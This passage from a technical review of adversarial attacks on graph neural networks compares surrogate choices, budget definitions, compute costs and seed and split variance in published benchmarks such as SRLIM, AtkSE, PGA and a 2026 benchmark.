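Across all three budgets, SRLIM beats EpoAtk in all nine comparisons on GCN victims, by an average of 1.0 points, and in seven of nine on ChebNet, where the average gain is 0.4 points. The new surrogate seems to help, but the smallest gains mean little. Liu and colleagues give no standard deviations, and their table doesn't support their remark that even a 0.1-point improvement is significant. If single runs had a standard deviation of half a point, the difference between two averages of 18 runs would have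 a standard error of about 0.17 points.

Changing the victim has a much larger effect. On Cora-ML, SRLIM adds 11.7 points of error to a GCN but only 1.4 to ChebNet. Among the older attacks, EpoAtk beats Meta-Self in all nine comparisons on a GCN but loses six of nine on ChebNet, so a tester who used only ChebNet victims would probably rank Meta-Self higher.

### AtkSE: correcting unreliable gradients

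Even two surrogates with the same architecture can disagree about which edge to flip. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, retrained a surrogate 500 times on one graph from different initial weights and recorded the gradients of two edges. The averages were about 0.004 and 0.007, and flipping the edge with the higher average did more damage. But the gradients varied so much between runs that a single surrogate could rank the edges in the wrong order. This is a graph counterpart of the instability that V measures, except that the initial weights changed instead of the training data.

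Their attack, AtkSE, makes one flip at a time and applies three corrections:

- To reduce the effect of random initial weights, it adds 0.8 times the previous round's accumulated gradient to the new one. A gradient from five rounds ago still has about a third of its original weight.
- To reduce sensitivity to small changes in the input, it averages the gradient over five copies of the graph with slight random noise in the node features.
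- To allow for the jump from 0 to 1, it takes the 64 most promising flips and averages each one's gradient at the edge values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

Liu and colleagues describe computing the basic gradient by training the surrogate, holding its weights fixed and differentiating with respect to the edges. This corresponds to the first part of the Metattack formula, with retraining after each edge flip.

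They tested AtkSE under poisoning with a budget of 5% of the edges, averaging ten repeats. The victims were a GCN and GraphSAGE, a GNN that samples a node's neighbours. The GCN victim differed from the surrogate in its number of hidden units and in whether it was linear. On Cora with this victim, accuracy fell from 81.7% to 75.8% under Meta-Self and to 73.7% under AtkSE. The table gives AtkSE's advantage over Meta-Self in points of accuracy:

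| Victim | Cora | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 2.1 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| GraphSAGE | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −1.5 | 0.3 |

Most of the improvement disappears when the victim model is from a different family than the surrogate. The loss on PolBlogs is hard to interpret because Meta-Self's result there has a spread of 2.6 points.

AtkSE changes both the search and the gradient, so its total gain does not measure the surrogate's share. Liu and colleagues also removed each correction in turn. Averaged over the eight tests, victim models kept 0.9 points more accuracy without the memory of earlier gradients, 0.8 more without the improved search (candidate selection and averaging over edge values), and 0.5 more without the noisy copies. The memory of earlier gradients, which corrects for random initial weights, therefore helped about as much as the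 improved search.

The two 2022 papers share their first two authors, three graphs and a 5% budget, yet they rank Meta-Self and EpoAtk in opposite orders on GCN victims:

| Misclassification rate, GCN victim | Cora | Cora-ML | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Self, in the SRLIM paper | 26.8% | 21.9% | 38.5% |
| Meta-Self, in the AtkSE paper | 24.2% | 23.8% | 39.6% |
| EpoAtk, in the SRLIM paper | 29.6% | 28.4% | 39.4% |
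| EpoAtk, in the AtkSE paper | 23.0% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

Meta-Self's rate differs by less than three points between the two papers, while EpoAtk's drops by 5.7 to 9.7 points, possibly because the GCN victim shared the surrogate's architecture in the SRLIM paper but not in the AtkSE paper. EpoAtk's weak results on ChebNet fit this explanation. Different splits or code could also be responsible, and neither paper tests the cause.

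### Swapping a GCN for an SGC

A more direct test is to keep the attack and change its surrogate. *Simple and Efficient Partial Graph Adversarial Attack* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) does this with PGA, an untargeted evasion attack that concentrates its budget on vulnerable nodes. PGA uses the surrogate's scores to help select nodes with few links and small margins, then uses its gradients to choose which edges to flip.

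Zhu and colleagues ran PGA with a GCN surrogate and with an SGC surrogate on Cora, Citeseer, Cora-ML and PubMed, with a budget of 5% of the edges. They attacked ten victims, five of which had defences. Besides GCN, SGC and GraphSAGE, the undefended victims were GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and APPNP, which spreads predictions over the graph with a method related to PageRank. The table shows how many more points of accuracy the victim lost when PGA used the GCN surrogate instead of the SGC:

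| Victim | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML | PubMed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 6.3 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 7.5 |
| SGC | −0.9 | 1.5 | −2.4 | −3.9 | −1.4 |
| GAT | 2.3 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| GraphSAGE | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| APPNP | 2.3 | 1.9 | 7.0 | 11.9 | 5.8 |
| Average of five defended models | 3.1 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 7.4 | 4.0 |

The GCN surrogate did better in 37 of the 40 comparisons, and all three exceptions had an SGC as the victim. The GCN surrogate thus has a general advantage, p, and a surrogate gets a separate bonus, q, when its architecture matches the victim's. We can roughly estimate both from the first two rows. On a GCN victim, both effects favour the GCN surrogate, so p + q = 7.5. On an SGC victim, the bonus goes to the SGC surrogate, so p − q = −1.4. Hence p is about 3 points and q about 4.5.

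These amounts are large enough to change a ranking. With its usual GCN surrogate, PGA reduces a GCN's accuracy on Cora to 66.3%, ahead of GreedyRBCD (a greedy variant of PR-BCD) at 68.9%, PR-BCD at 70.3% and a version of PGD at 72.3%. With the SGC surrogate, PGA reduces accuracy only to 72.5%, which would put it fourth. It would also drop from first to fourth on Cora-ML and from first to third on Citeseer, but stay second on PubMed. Zhu and colleagues list the code for the rival attacks but not the surrogate each one used, so readers cannot tell how much of PGA's original lead came from its surrogate.

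The description of PGA's own surrogate is also unclear. Zhu and colleagues call it a GCN, but their formula leaves out the ReLU, which would make it equivalent to an SGC. Either the experiments used an ordinary GCN, or differences in training alone changed accuracy by up to 12 points.

Demontis and colleagues advise using simple surrogates for evasion, but their advice concerns stronger or weaker regularisation within one type of model. It does not imply that a linear model makes a better surrogate than a GCN, so it is consistent with the result that SGC, the simpler model, usually transferred worse.

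### What fixed surrogates do to the 2026 benchmark

Ngo and colleagues gave each attack one type of surrogate and kept it for all victim models, because a real attacker may not know the victim's architecture. They tuned surrogates and victims over the same hyperparameter ranges. This treats the attacks alike, but each rank still applies to the combination of an attack and its surrogate.

The results for PR-BCD, which used a GCN surrogate, show the effect of matching the surrogate to the victim. Under evasion with a GCN victim, PR-BCD beat Nettack in 10 of 15 settings, namely at all five budgets on both Cora and Citeseer. It fell behind FGA on the other undefended victims, GraphSAGE, GIN and PNA, which combine information from neighbours in other ways. On Cora, Nettack had the highest misclassification rate against each of these three at four of five budgets.

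A shared architecture was not enough on PubMed, where Nettack won all five settings with a GCN victim. The table shows the rates for one flip against a GCN:

| | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR-BCD, evasion | 32.1% | 34.5% | 29.6% |
| Nettack, evasion | 29.6% | 28.1% | 33.7% |
| PR-BCD, poisoning | 32.8% | 34.3% | 29.6% |
| Nettack, poisoning | 33.5% | 36.4% | 34.1% |

Retraining the victim also removed PR-BCD's lead on Cora and Citeseer, even though the surrogate and victim still had the same architecture. The differences on Cora are small, and single runs there seem to vary by about four points.

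The comparison with FGA suggests that mismatch affects some attacks more than others. The original FGA also computes gradients on a GCN. If the benchmark kept that surrogate, both attacks had the same mismatch on GraphSAGE, GIN and PNA, and it weakened PR-BCD's flips more. PR-BCD's search may fit the surrogate more closely, but results with only one surrogate per attack are not enough to tell.

On OGB-ArXiv, a citation graph with 169,343 nodes, the attack with the less similar surrogate was stronger. With five flips against a GCN, SGA, which in its original form uses an SGC as its surrogate, caused errors on 58.7% of targets, compared with 39.3% for PR-BCD. Against GraphSAGE, the error rates were further apart, at 71.3% for SGA and 28.0% for PR-BCD. These figures come from one data split and three runs, but SGA's 19-point lead against the GCN despite the less similar surrogate suggests that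 its search worked better on this graph.

### A test grid for attacks, surrogates and victims

To separate the attack from the match, a tester can run every attack on several surrogates and apply each resulting graph to several victims. The data splits, target nodes and budgets must stay the same throughout. Here is a small grid with invented misclassification rates:

| Attack and surrogate | GCN victim | GraphSAGE victim |
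|---|---|---|
| Attack A on a GCN | 50% | 30% |
| Attack A on an SGC | 40% | 28% |
| Attack B on a GCN | 54% | 36% |
| Attack B on an SGC | 44% | 34% |

If A's default surrogate is a GCN and B's is an SGC, a benchmark that keeps those defaults would show only the first and last rows. A would appear stronger against GCNs (50% to 44%) and B against GraphSAGE (34% to 30%). In the full grid, B wins by four to six points whenever both attacks use the same surrogate. Replacing the SGC surrogate with a GCN adds ten points against the GCN victim but only two against GraphSAGE, so most of the ten-point gain comes from the surrogate and victim having the same architecture.

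The grid should contain at least one victim with the same architecture as each surrogate but different initial weights. Adding a victim from the same family but with a different width would test the explanation for EpoAtk's change in results. Another row, with the attack computed on the victim itself, would show how well the search works without transfer.

A grid of six attacks, three surrogates and four victims has 72 combinations, but the tester computes only 18 sets of flips for each data split and budget because a gray-box attack never uses the victim. Under evasion, each extra victim needs only new predictions. Poisoning takes more computation because the tester must retrain every victim on every altered graph. For targeted attacks, the tester must choose nodes that all the victims classify correctly so that the same flips can be reused. This excludes nodes that are difficult for some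 victims to classify, so attack success rates may be lower than in a test with separate targets for each victim.

Some attacks cannot use every surrogate efficiently. Nettack's fast update formula works only for a linear surrogate, and with an ordinary GCN it would have to recompute the model's output for each possible flip. FGA, PGD and PR-BCD need only a differentiable model, so they can also run on Nettack's linear surrogate. A tester who cannot run every combination can run all four attacks on that surrogate and publish the results beside those from each attack's usual surrogate.

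## How the size and form of the budget change the order of attacks

Two testers can use the same graph, surrogate and victim, report the same budget, and still allow very different changes to the graph. Published budgets come in several forms, and even when the budget is simply a number of flips, one attack can do better at one flip and another at five.

### Five kinds of limit

- A fixed number of flips per target. Ngo and colleagues use one to five, and Chen and colleagues allowed up to 20.
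- A number tied to the target's degree. Zügner and colleagues allow the degree plus two. Geisler and colleagues multiply the degree by a factor ε of 0.25, 0.5 or 1.
- A share of all edges, which is usual for untargeted attacks. With m edges in the graph, Δ = ε · m.
- A global limit with a cap per node. The total must stay within Δ, and the flips at each node v must also stay within that node's own limit. A flip between two nodes counts against both caps.
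- A joint limit on edges and features: Σ |X′(u,i) − X(u,i)| + Σ |A′(u,v) − A(u,v)| ≤ Δ, where the second sum runs over pairs with u < v.

A fixed budget allows the same number of flips for every target node, while a budget tied to degree varies with the number of links the target has. The table shows how many flips each rule allows, rounded down, and how large that number is relative to the target's existing links.

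| Rule | 1 link | 4 links | 15 links | 100 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five flips | 5 (500%) | 5 (125%) | 5 (33%) | 5 (5%) |
| Degree plus two | 3 (300%) | 6 (150%) | 17 (113%) | 102 (102%) |
| Half the degree | 0 | 2 (50%) | 7 (47%) | 50 (50%) |

Five edge flips can change most of the neighbourhood of a paper with one citation link, but only a small part of the neighbourhood of a paper with many. Ngo and colleagues gave every target the same budget in their tests on Cora, and the average misclassification rate under Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD fell from 88% for nodes with one link to 18% for nodes with 15.

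A budget of half a node's degree allows no flips for a node with one link. Geisler and colleagues therefore choose targets separately for each ε, so that each target gets at least one flip. At ε = 0.25 a target needs at least four links, while at ε = 1 any node with a link qualifies. Raising ε changes both the budget and the targets, so a curve of success against ε mixes the two effects.

When the budget is a share of all edges, its size depends on how many edges the tester counts. Ngo and colleagues list 5,069 edges for Cora, and five percent of that is 253 flips. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) count 5,278 in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, which gives 263, and Kipf and Welling's 5,429 would give 271. The graph's density matters far more. Squirrel, a graph of Wikipedia pages and their mutual links, has 217,073 edges among 5,201 nodes. Five percent of those edges is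 about two flips per node, compared with 0.09 on Cora.

A targeted test with 50 targets and five flips each uses 250 flips, almost the same as the 253 that make up 5% of Cora's links. But the tester fixes the targets in advance, while an untargeted attack can select the weakest nodes. With 253 flips and no cap per node, it could make three flips at each of 84 nodes. If the cap were the node's degree, it could make only one flip at a node with one link. This cap would probably hurt an attack like PGA, which selects nodes with few links, more than one that spreads its flips widely.

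A joint limit has to set how much a feature change counts relative to an edge change. On Cora, adding a word counts the same as adding a citation. OGB-ArXiv has continuous features, so under the formula above a change of 0.1 in one feature counts as a tenth of a flip. Nothing in the problem justifies either weighting. Ngo and colleagues also ran feature versions of five attacks on the three citation graphs, and Nettack and FGA came first and second, with average ranks of 1.52 and 2.56.

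### Flips, matrix entries and unused budget

An undirected edge flip changes two entries in the adjacency matrix, so the size of a budget depends on whether the tester counts flips or entries. Zügner and colleagues and Ngo and colleagues count flips. Geisler and colleagues define the budget as the number of changed entries, which would count each undirected flip twice. But on undirected graphs their attack searches only one side of the matrix's diagonal, where each flip counts once. Someone who reimplemented the attack from the definition alone could accidentally halve its budget.

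The same mistake can happen with budgets set as percentages. Cora's 5,069 edges fill 10,138 entries in the adjacency matrix. A tester who takes 5% of the entries and treats the result as flips allows 506 flips. One who takes 5% of the edges and treats the result as entries allows 126, because each flip changes two entries. Both would report a 5% budget, although the first allows four times as many flips.

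A twofold difference in budget is enough to outweigh the differences between attacks. When poisoning a GCN on Cora, the six published attacks in the 2026 benchmark reach 29% to 33% with one flip and 48% to 54% with two. The weakest attack with two flips beats the strongest with one by almost 15 points.

Attacks can also leave part of their budget unused. PGD and PR-BCD work with flip probabilities, and as *Poisoning × Evasion* explains, their projection step enforces the budget only in expectation. Suppose the budget is five and the search ends with ten pairs at a probability of 0.5 each. A random draw contains five flips on average, but only about a quarter of draws contain exactly five. The attack discards draws that exceed the budget, and the rest average four flips. It then keeps the most damaging draw it finds, which may use fewer than five. Publishing the average number of flips made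 would show whether a weak result comes from poor flips or from too few of them.

### From one flip to five

On PubMed with a GCN victim under evasion, the benchmark of Ngo and colleagues gives these misclassification rates for three of its attacks:

| Flips | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 33.73% | 55.73% | 57.47% | 58.67% | 58.67% |
| GOttack | 35.87% | 48.00% | 56.13% | 58.13% | 59.60% |
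| PGD | 34.13% | 40.67% | 40.93% | 44.80% | 44.93% |

On PubMed, PGD and Nettack perform equally well at one flip, but Nettack leads by 14 points at five. A study limited to single flips would miss this difference. Nettack gains 22 points from its second flip, which moves it from fifth of the six published attacks to first. GOttack leads at one flip and again at five. PGD may improve slowly because it samples at random and can easily miss good combinations among PubMed's 194 million pairs of nodes. The benchmark does not test this explanation. On Cora, which has 3.7 million pairs, PGD trails Nettack by only 4.5 points at five flips.

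With poisoning on Cora, again with a GCN, the order instead changes a lot, while the rates hardly differ. Ranks among the six published attacks are in brackets.

| Flips | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 33.47% (1) | 51.87% (2) | 58.67% (1) | 62.13% (1) | 63.07% (5) |
| GOttack | 33.33% (2) | 51.47% (3) | 57.73% (2) | 61.07% (2) | 63.20% (4) |
| PR-BCD | 32.80% (3) | 53.87% (1) | 57.60% (3) | 60.67% (3) | 63.73% (2.5) |
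| PGD | 31.73% (4) | 48.80% (5) | 55.60% (6) | 59.33% (6) | 58.53% (6) |
| FGA | 30.00% (5) | 50.00% (4) | 56.27% (4) | 60.53% (4) | 65.07% (1) |
| SGA | 29.33% (6) | 48.13% (6) | 55.87% (5) | 60.00% (5) | 63.73% (2.5) |

When the budget grows from one flip to five, Nettack drops from first to fifth and FGA rises from fifth to first. Each rate comes from 750 attacks (50 targets in each of three runs on five splits), so one target changes the rate by 0.13 percentage points. At one flip, Nettack leads GOttack by one target. At five flips, it trails FGA by 15 targets, or 2 percentage points, and five targets separate second place from fifth. Gaps this small may well be due to chance.

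The average rank also depends on which budgets are tested. Over all five budgets in this table, Nettack has the best average rank (2.0), followed by PR-BCD (2.5) and GOttack (2.6). With only the one-flip and five-flip budgets, PR-BCD would rank first at 2.75, and Nettack, GOttack and FGA would tie at 3.

Much larger reversals occur on Squirrel, a heterophilic graph, where most links join nodes of different classes. Ngo and colleagues included a simple baseline, L¹D-RND, which adds or removes a link at the target with equal probability. To add a link, it samples some random nodes and picks the one with the most neighbours. To remove a link, it samples some of the target's neighbours and disconnects the one with the largest feature values around it. Under evasion with a GCN and one flip, this baseline reached 24.9%, fifth of seven and 45 points behind PR-BCD. With three flips it reached 72.8%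 and came first, while PR-BCD stayed at about 70%. One possible reason is that, with only one flip, the baseline often makes a harmless removal. Its one-flip result also has a standard deviation of 33 points.

Allowing more flips can even produce fewer errors. On PubMed under poisoning, the baseline's error rate against the PNA victim fell from 39.3% with one flip to 23.5% with five. The budget is an upper limit, so an attacker allowed five flips can always do at least as much damage as one allowed a single flip. An error rate that falls as the budget grows therefore reflects noise or a poor choice of flips.

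Geisler and colleagues compared PR-BCD with SGA at budgets tied to degree. PR-BCD attacked the GCN victim directly, while SGA used its SGC surrogate. Success rates are in the order PR-BCD, SGA:

| Budget as a share of degree | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, evasion | 38%, 36% | 65%, 51% | 96%, 82% |
| Cora-ML, poisoning | 46%, 47% | 79%, 64% | 97%, 95% |
| OGB-ArXiv, evasion | 92%, 58% | 100%, 90% | 100%, 98% |

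In poisoning attacks on Cora-ML, the methods look equal at the smallest budget and nearly equal at the largest, but PR-BCD leads by 15 points in between. On OGB-ArXiv, its lead shrinks from 34 points to 2 as the budget grows and both attacks approach complete success. Attacks can be told apart only at budgets where some of them still fail, and those budgets differ from graph to graph. Publishing the success rate at every budget, perhaps with the area under the curve as a summary, is safer than picking one budget for all graphs.

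### When the added edges change the right answer

People can't check by eye that an altered graph with thousands of nodes has kept its meaning, as they can check that an altered photograph still shows a dog. Nettack's rule about the degree distribution doesn't protect that meaning. Gosch and colleagues point out that repeatedly swapping the endpoints of two random edges can rewire the whole graph while preserving the degree distribution.

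To measure the problem, they used artificial graphs whose true structure they knew. Each node is assigned to one of two classes at random, with equal probability. Its features are random numbers centred on the mean of its class, and the two means lie K standard deviations apart. Two nodes are linked with probability 0.63% if they belong to the same class and 0.15% if they don't. With 1,000 nodes, these probabilities produce about as many same-class and different-class links per node as in Cora.

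Because the probabilities are known, it is possible to calculate which class is most likely for a node given its features and links. No classifier can do better on average. For a node with typical features, s links to its own class and o links to the other class, the log-odds in favour of its own class are roughly:

log-odds ≈ K²/2 + 1.44 · (s − o)

The first term is the evidence from the features. Each link to the node's own class adds ln(0.63/0.15), or about 1.44, and each link to the other class subtracts the same amount. With K = 1, a node with three links to its own class and one to the other starts at 0.5 + 2.88 = 3.38. Two false links to the other class reduce this to 0.5, and a third reduces it to −0.94, which makes the other class more likely. With K = 3, the features are more informative, so the same node starts at 7.38 and the attacker needs six false links.

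Gosch and colleagues generated ten graphs for each value of K and added 1,000 test nodes to each, one at a time. They connected each test node to Δ nodes of the other class with similar features, then recalculated its most likely class. The table shows the share of test nodes whose most likely class changed, and the highest accuracy a classifier can reach from features alone.

| | K = 1 | K = 1.5 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
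|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from features alone | 68.4% | 76.5% | 83.4% | 92.6% | 99.3% |
| Class changed, 1 flip | 9.1% | 6.8% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 flips | 25.7% | 19.8% | 14.1% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| 4 flips | 66.6% | 58.1% | 47.0% | 25.7% | 3.4% |
| Degree | 55.4% | 49.1% | 39.6% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| Degree plus two | 99.4% | 92.9% | 80.5% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

Nettack's original budget allows as many flips as the target node's degree plus two. That is enough to change the correct class of most nodes, unless their features nearly determine it. If a GNN then predicts the new class, the usual score counts an error, even though the prediction is correct for the altered graph. One flip rarely changes the correct class, so a lead at one flip is better evidence that an attack has found a weakness in the model than a lead at four or five. A budget set as a share of all edges, with no cap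 per node, can be worse still, because the attacker may put more than degree plus two flips on a single node.

The same experiments also revealed the opposite fault, which Gosch and colleagues call over-robustness: the GNN keeps its old prediction after the most likely class has changed. To measure it, they count the changes a model withstands before the class changes and the changes it withstands in total, divide each count by the node's degree, and average each over the nodes. Over-robustness is one minus the ratio of the first average to the second. If a model withstands changes to 50% of a node's links, but the class has already changed after 35%, its over-robustness is 1 − 0.35/0.5 = 30%. With K = 0.5 and a budget equal to the degree, a GCN's over-robustness was 30.3% under the weak attack described above and 11.4% under Nettack. Correcting for changed classes did not alter the ranking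 of models by robustness under a strong attack, but could alter it considerably under a weak one.

It is unclear how far this carries over to real graphs. The artificial graphs have two classes, and links mostly join nodes of the same class. With seven classes, random false links may point to several wrong classes, so none gains much support. Nobody knows the true probabilities on a real graph, so Gosch and colleagues could test the idea only indirectly. On Cora-ML, they linked test nodes to more and more nodes of one wrong class. Half of the nodes that originally had one link kept their GCN prediction after more than ten such links were added. The researchers suspect over-robustness among the most resistant nodes but cannot measure it.

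The attack changes the class that the evidence supports, but not the node's true class. A false citation does not change a paper's topic, and a fraudster who acquires respectable contacts is still a fraudster. Even in the artificial graphs, each node gets its class before its links. An attacker who causes a wrong decision this way has still succeeded, and the victim suffers a real loss. But the best possible classifier would have made the same mistake, so we learn little about GNNs from the result. We also learn little about the attacks, because at such budgets almost any set of links to the wrong class would work, and careful selection is less likely to matter.

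For untargeted attacks, the accuracy of a model that ignores edges sets a practical limit on how much damage is worth measuring. Geisler and colleagues found that changing about 2% of the edges of Products, a graph with 2.4 million nodes, pushed accuracy below 60%, roughly what a plain neural network achieves from the features alone. Below that level, the operator would do better to ignore the edges, so further damage to the GNN has little practical meaning.

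### Time and memory as a second budget

Attacks also take computing time. The table shows misclassification rates for poisoning attacks against a GCN on PubMed, and the seconds that Ngo and colleagues needed to compute the flips for 50 targets.

| Attack | Rate, 5 flips | Seconds, 1 flip | Seconds, 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOttack | 59.2% | 154 | 554 |
| Nettack | 58.4% | 424 | 1,754 |
| FGA | 58.0% | 14 | 59 |
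| PR-BCD | 54.4% | 174 | 173 |
| SGA | 54.4% | 18 | 20 |
| PGD | 45.5% | 4,115 | 3,689 |
| L¹D-RND | 23.2% | 2 | 2 |

With unlimited time, GOttack ranks narrowly first. With a limit of one minute per 50 targets, FGA ranks first, and with 30 seconds, SGA does. FGA scores 1.2 points lower than GOttack but takes about a ninth of the time. For one flip on Cora, Ngo and colleagues report 0.36 seconds for FGA and 8.1 seconds for GOttack, although they call GOttack the fastest gradient-based attack on Cora and Citeseer.

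Nettack, GOttack and FGA choose flips one at a time, so their running time grows almost in proportion to the budget. PGD and PR-BCD update all their probabilities together, so the running time of each stays about the same for any small budget. On PubMed, GOttack is slightly faster than PR-BCD at one flip but takes three times as long at five.

Memory sets a harder limit for attacks such as FGA and PGD, which work with every pair of nodes at once. Geisler and colleagues compare the size of the full adjacency matrix with that of a list of the existing edges. At four bytes per entry, the full matrix of OGB-ArXiv takes 169,343² × 4 bytes, or about 115 GB. A list of its 1,166,243 edges, at 20 bytes each, takes 23 MB. The graphics cards in the 2026 benchmark had 44 GB. A full attack also needs more memory than the matrix alone. On PubMed it needs about 20 GB, of which the matrix takes 1.56 GB.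 If that total grows with the square of the number of nodes, an attack on OGB-ArXiv would need roughly 1.5 TB. PR-BCD avoids the problem by working on one block of pairs at a time.

The benchmark's memory figures are hard to reconcile with this. Ngo and colleagues list about 330 MB for FGA on both Cora and PubMed, but they also write that FGA needs the full matrix, and the full matrix for PubMed would take almost five times that much memory by itself. Their measurement presumably leaves something out.

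They also capped computation at 120 hours. On OGB-ArXiv, FGA and PGD ran out of memory, while Nettack and GOttack ran but were too slow for the full set of tests. Only SGA, PR-BCD and the deliberately simple baseline completed it, against two victims, a GCN and GraphSAGE. SGA therefore ranked first among only three methods on this graph.

The published times give a rough estimate of what the cap excluded. Once the surrogate was trained, one flip on OGB-ArXiv took Nettack about 1,256 seconds, GOttack 615, PR-BCD 13 and SGA 0.5. These appear to be times per target, because multiplying the equivalent Nettack and GOttack figures for Cora and PubMed by 50 gives close to the totals for 50 targets. Three runs of 50 one-flip attacks would then take Nettack about 52 hours and GOttack 26, both within the cap. Because these attacks choose their flips in sequence, a tester can compute five flips once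 and use the first one, two, three and four as the results for smaller budgets. With this shortcut, GOttack would need an estimated 74 hours for all five budgets and Nettack about 200. Without it, both would exceed 120 hours.

The three attacks that finished produced these rates under evasion:

| Flips | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA, GCN victim | 36.7% | 48.7% | 56.0% | 57.3% | 58.7% |
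| PR-BCD, GCN victim | 23.3% | 34.0% | 38.0% | 40.7% | 39.3% |
| L¹D-RND, GCN victim | 16.0% | 30.7% | 36.0% | 38.0% | 36.7% |
| SGA, GraphSAGE victim | 40.7% | 56.0% | 63.3% | 72.0% | 71.3% |
| PR-BCD, GraphSAGE victim | 20.7% | 24.7% | 22.0% | 24.7% | 28.0% |
| L¹D-RND, GraphSAGE victim | 16.7% | 27.3% | 33.3% | 29.3% | 34.7% |

On the GCN, PR-BCD beats the baseline by 7 points at one flip but by less than 3 points at five flips. On GraphSAGE, it beats the baseline at one flip but trails it at every larger budget.

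SGA's clear lead in the benchmark contradicts the result of Geisler and colleagues, where PR-BCD beat SGA by 34 points on the same graph with a budget of a quarter of the target's degree. They ran PR-BCD directly on the victim, while the benchmark computed its flips on a separate GCN. Their budget also grew with the target's degree, so a paper with 100 links received 25 flips even at the lowest setting, five times the benchmark's maximum. The benchmark's targets also include the ten correctly classified test nodes with the most links, for which five flips are a tiny change. Running PR-BCD directly on the victim with one to five flips, on the benchmark's targets, would show how much of the reversal comes from the surrogate and how much from the budget and the targets.

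## How many splits and seeds a ranking needs

In many of the results above, the top two attacks are only one or two points apart, a gap that chance alone could produce. To judge a ranking, readers need to know where the variation between runs comes from and how quickly averaging reduces it.

### Five sources of chance

A gray-box misclassification rate depends on at least five random choices:

- The data split. It determines which labels the surrogate and the victim learn from, and which nodes can be targets.
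- The victim's initial weights. GCNs trained on the same split from different seeds agree on most nodes but can differ on those with small margins. Under poisoning, retraining adds a second random start.
- The surrogate's initial weights. They can change which edge looks best, as the AtkSE experiments showed.
- Randomness inside the attack. PGD and PR-BCD involve random draws, while Nettack's direct attack doesn't.
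- The target nodes. In a test with 50 targets, each one changes the rate by two points.

*Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation* (Shchur, Mumme and colleagues, 2018) showed that the choice of split could change how GNNs ranked. Ngo and colleagues credit the concern about splits to this paper, which appeared in the same year as Nettack and FGA. A comparison of attacks is even more sensitive to the split, because the split affects two models and the list of targets.

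Averaging over more seeds doesn't remove the effect of the initialisation scheme, the rule for drawing a model's starting weights. Ngo and colleagues cite evidence that the scheme affects robustness, but they kept the usual one for each model and didn't test its effect. Their GCN uses one scheme, and GraphSAGE, GIN and PNA use another. Part of any difference in robustness between the GCN and the other three could therefore come from the scheme.

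To measure one source of chance, a tester can vary it and hold the others fixed. The most useful distinction is between variation from split to split and variation between runs on the same split. If σ_s² and σ_r² are these two variances, then with K splits and R runs on each:

variance of the average rate = σ_s²/K + σ_r²/(K · R)

Extra runs reduce only the second term. Suppose both variances are 8, so that single runs have a standard deviation of 4 points. The standard error, which is the standard deviation of the average, is then:

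| Splits | Runs per split | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 1.46 points |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 1.27 points |
| 15 | 1 | 15 | 1.03 points |
| 15 | 3 | 45 | 0.84 points |

Fifteen runs on 15 splits give a more precise average than 500 runs on five. New splits cost more, however, if the tester tunes the victim on each one. Ngo and colleagues trained 2,187 versions of the GCN victim per split for this purpose. If preparing a split costs c_s and each run costs c_r, the best number of runs per split for a fixed total cost is:

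R = √( (c_s/c_r) · (σ_r²/σ_s²) )

With equal variances and a split that costs nine times as much as a run, R is 3.

Splits of the same graph also overlap. If each test set contains 80% of the nodes, two random test sets share about 80% of their members. Averaging over splits shows how an attack would do on new splits of Cora, but not on another citation graph.

Readers should check which sources of variation a published spread covers. With five flips against a GCN, SGA's rate has a spread of 1.15 points on OGB-ArXiv and 5.00 on Cora. The OGB-ArXiv figure comes from three runs on one split, so it leaves out the variance between splits, σ_s², and isn't evidence that results on the larger graph are more stable.

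### When the attacker and the victim share a seed

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* tests the effect of the victim's random seed. The researchers trained a model on the clean Cora-ML graph, computed an untargeted evasion attack against it, and then retrained the model on the altered graph with either the same seed or a different one. They did this for an ordinary GCN and for ProGNN, a defence that learns a corrected version of the graph during training.

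*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* reports that the attacks did more damage when the retrained model had the same seed as the model used to create the attack. The effect was particularly strong for ProGNN after the researchers had tuned its hyperparameters. In their first PGD attacks on ProGNN, the edge flips worked only if the seeds matched, because the attack had exploited peculiarities of one trained model that disappeared when training started from other weights.

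They reduced this dependence with auxiliary models, which are copies of the model trained on the clean graph from different seeds. At each step, PGD picks one copy at random and follows its gradient. Suppose three copies give these estimates of the damage from two possible flips:

| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Flip B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

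An attacker with only the first copy would choose flip B, which does little damage to the other two. With all three copies, the search tends to select flip A over many steps. ProGNN takes a long time to train, so the researchers dropped a term that is slow to compute from its training loss for the auxiliary models. They report that the attack remained as strong.

A gray-box attacker doesn't know the victim's seed, so a test that trains the surrogate and the victim with the same seed overstates what the attacker can do. This can happen by accident if a script resets one global seed before training each model. The risk is greatest when the two models have the same layers, because the same seed can then give them identical initial weights. The tester should draw the two seeds separately.

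Fixing a seed within the attack's search, by contrast, is a legitimate way to find better flips, provided that the victim in the final test has its own seed. GRAND, another defence, blanks out the features of randomly chosen nodes during training. When the same researchers attacked it, they used a single seed throughout the search, because changing the blanked nodes at each iteration made the optimisation very noisy.

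### Reusing one poisoned graph

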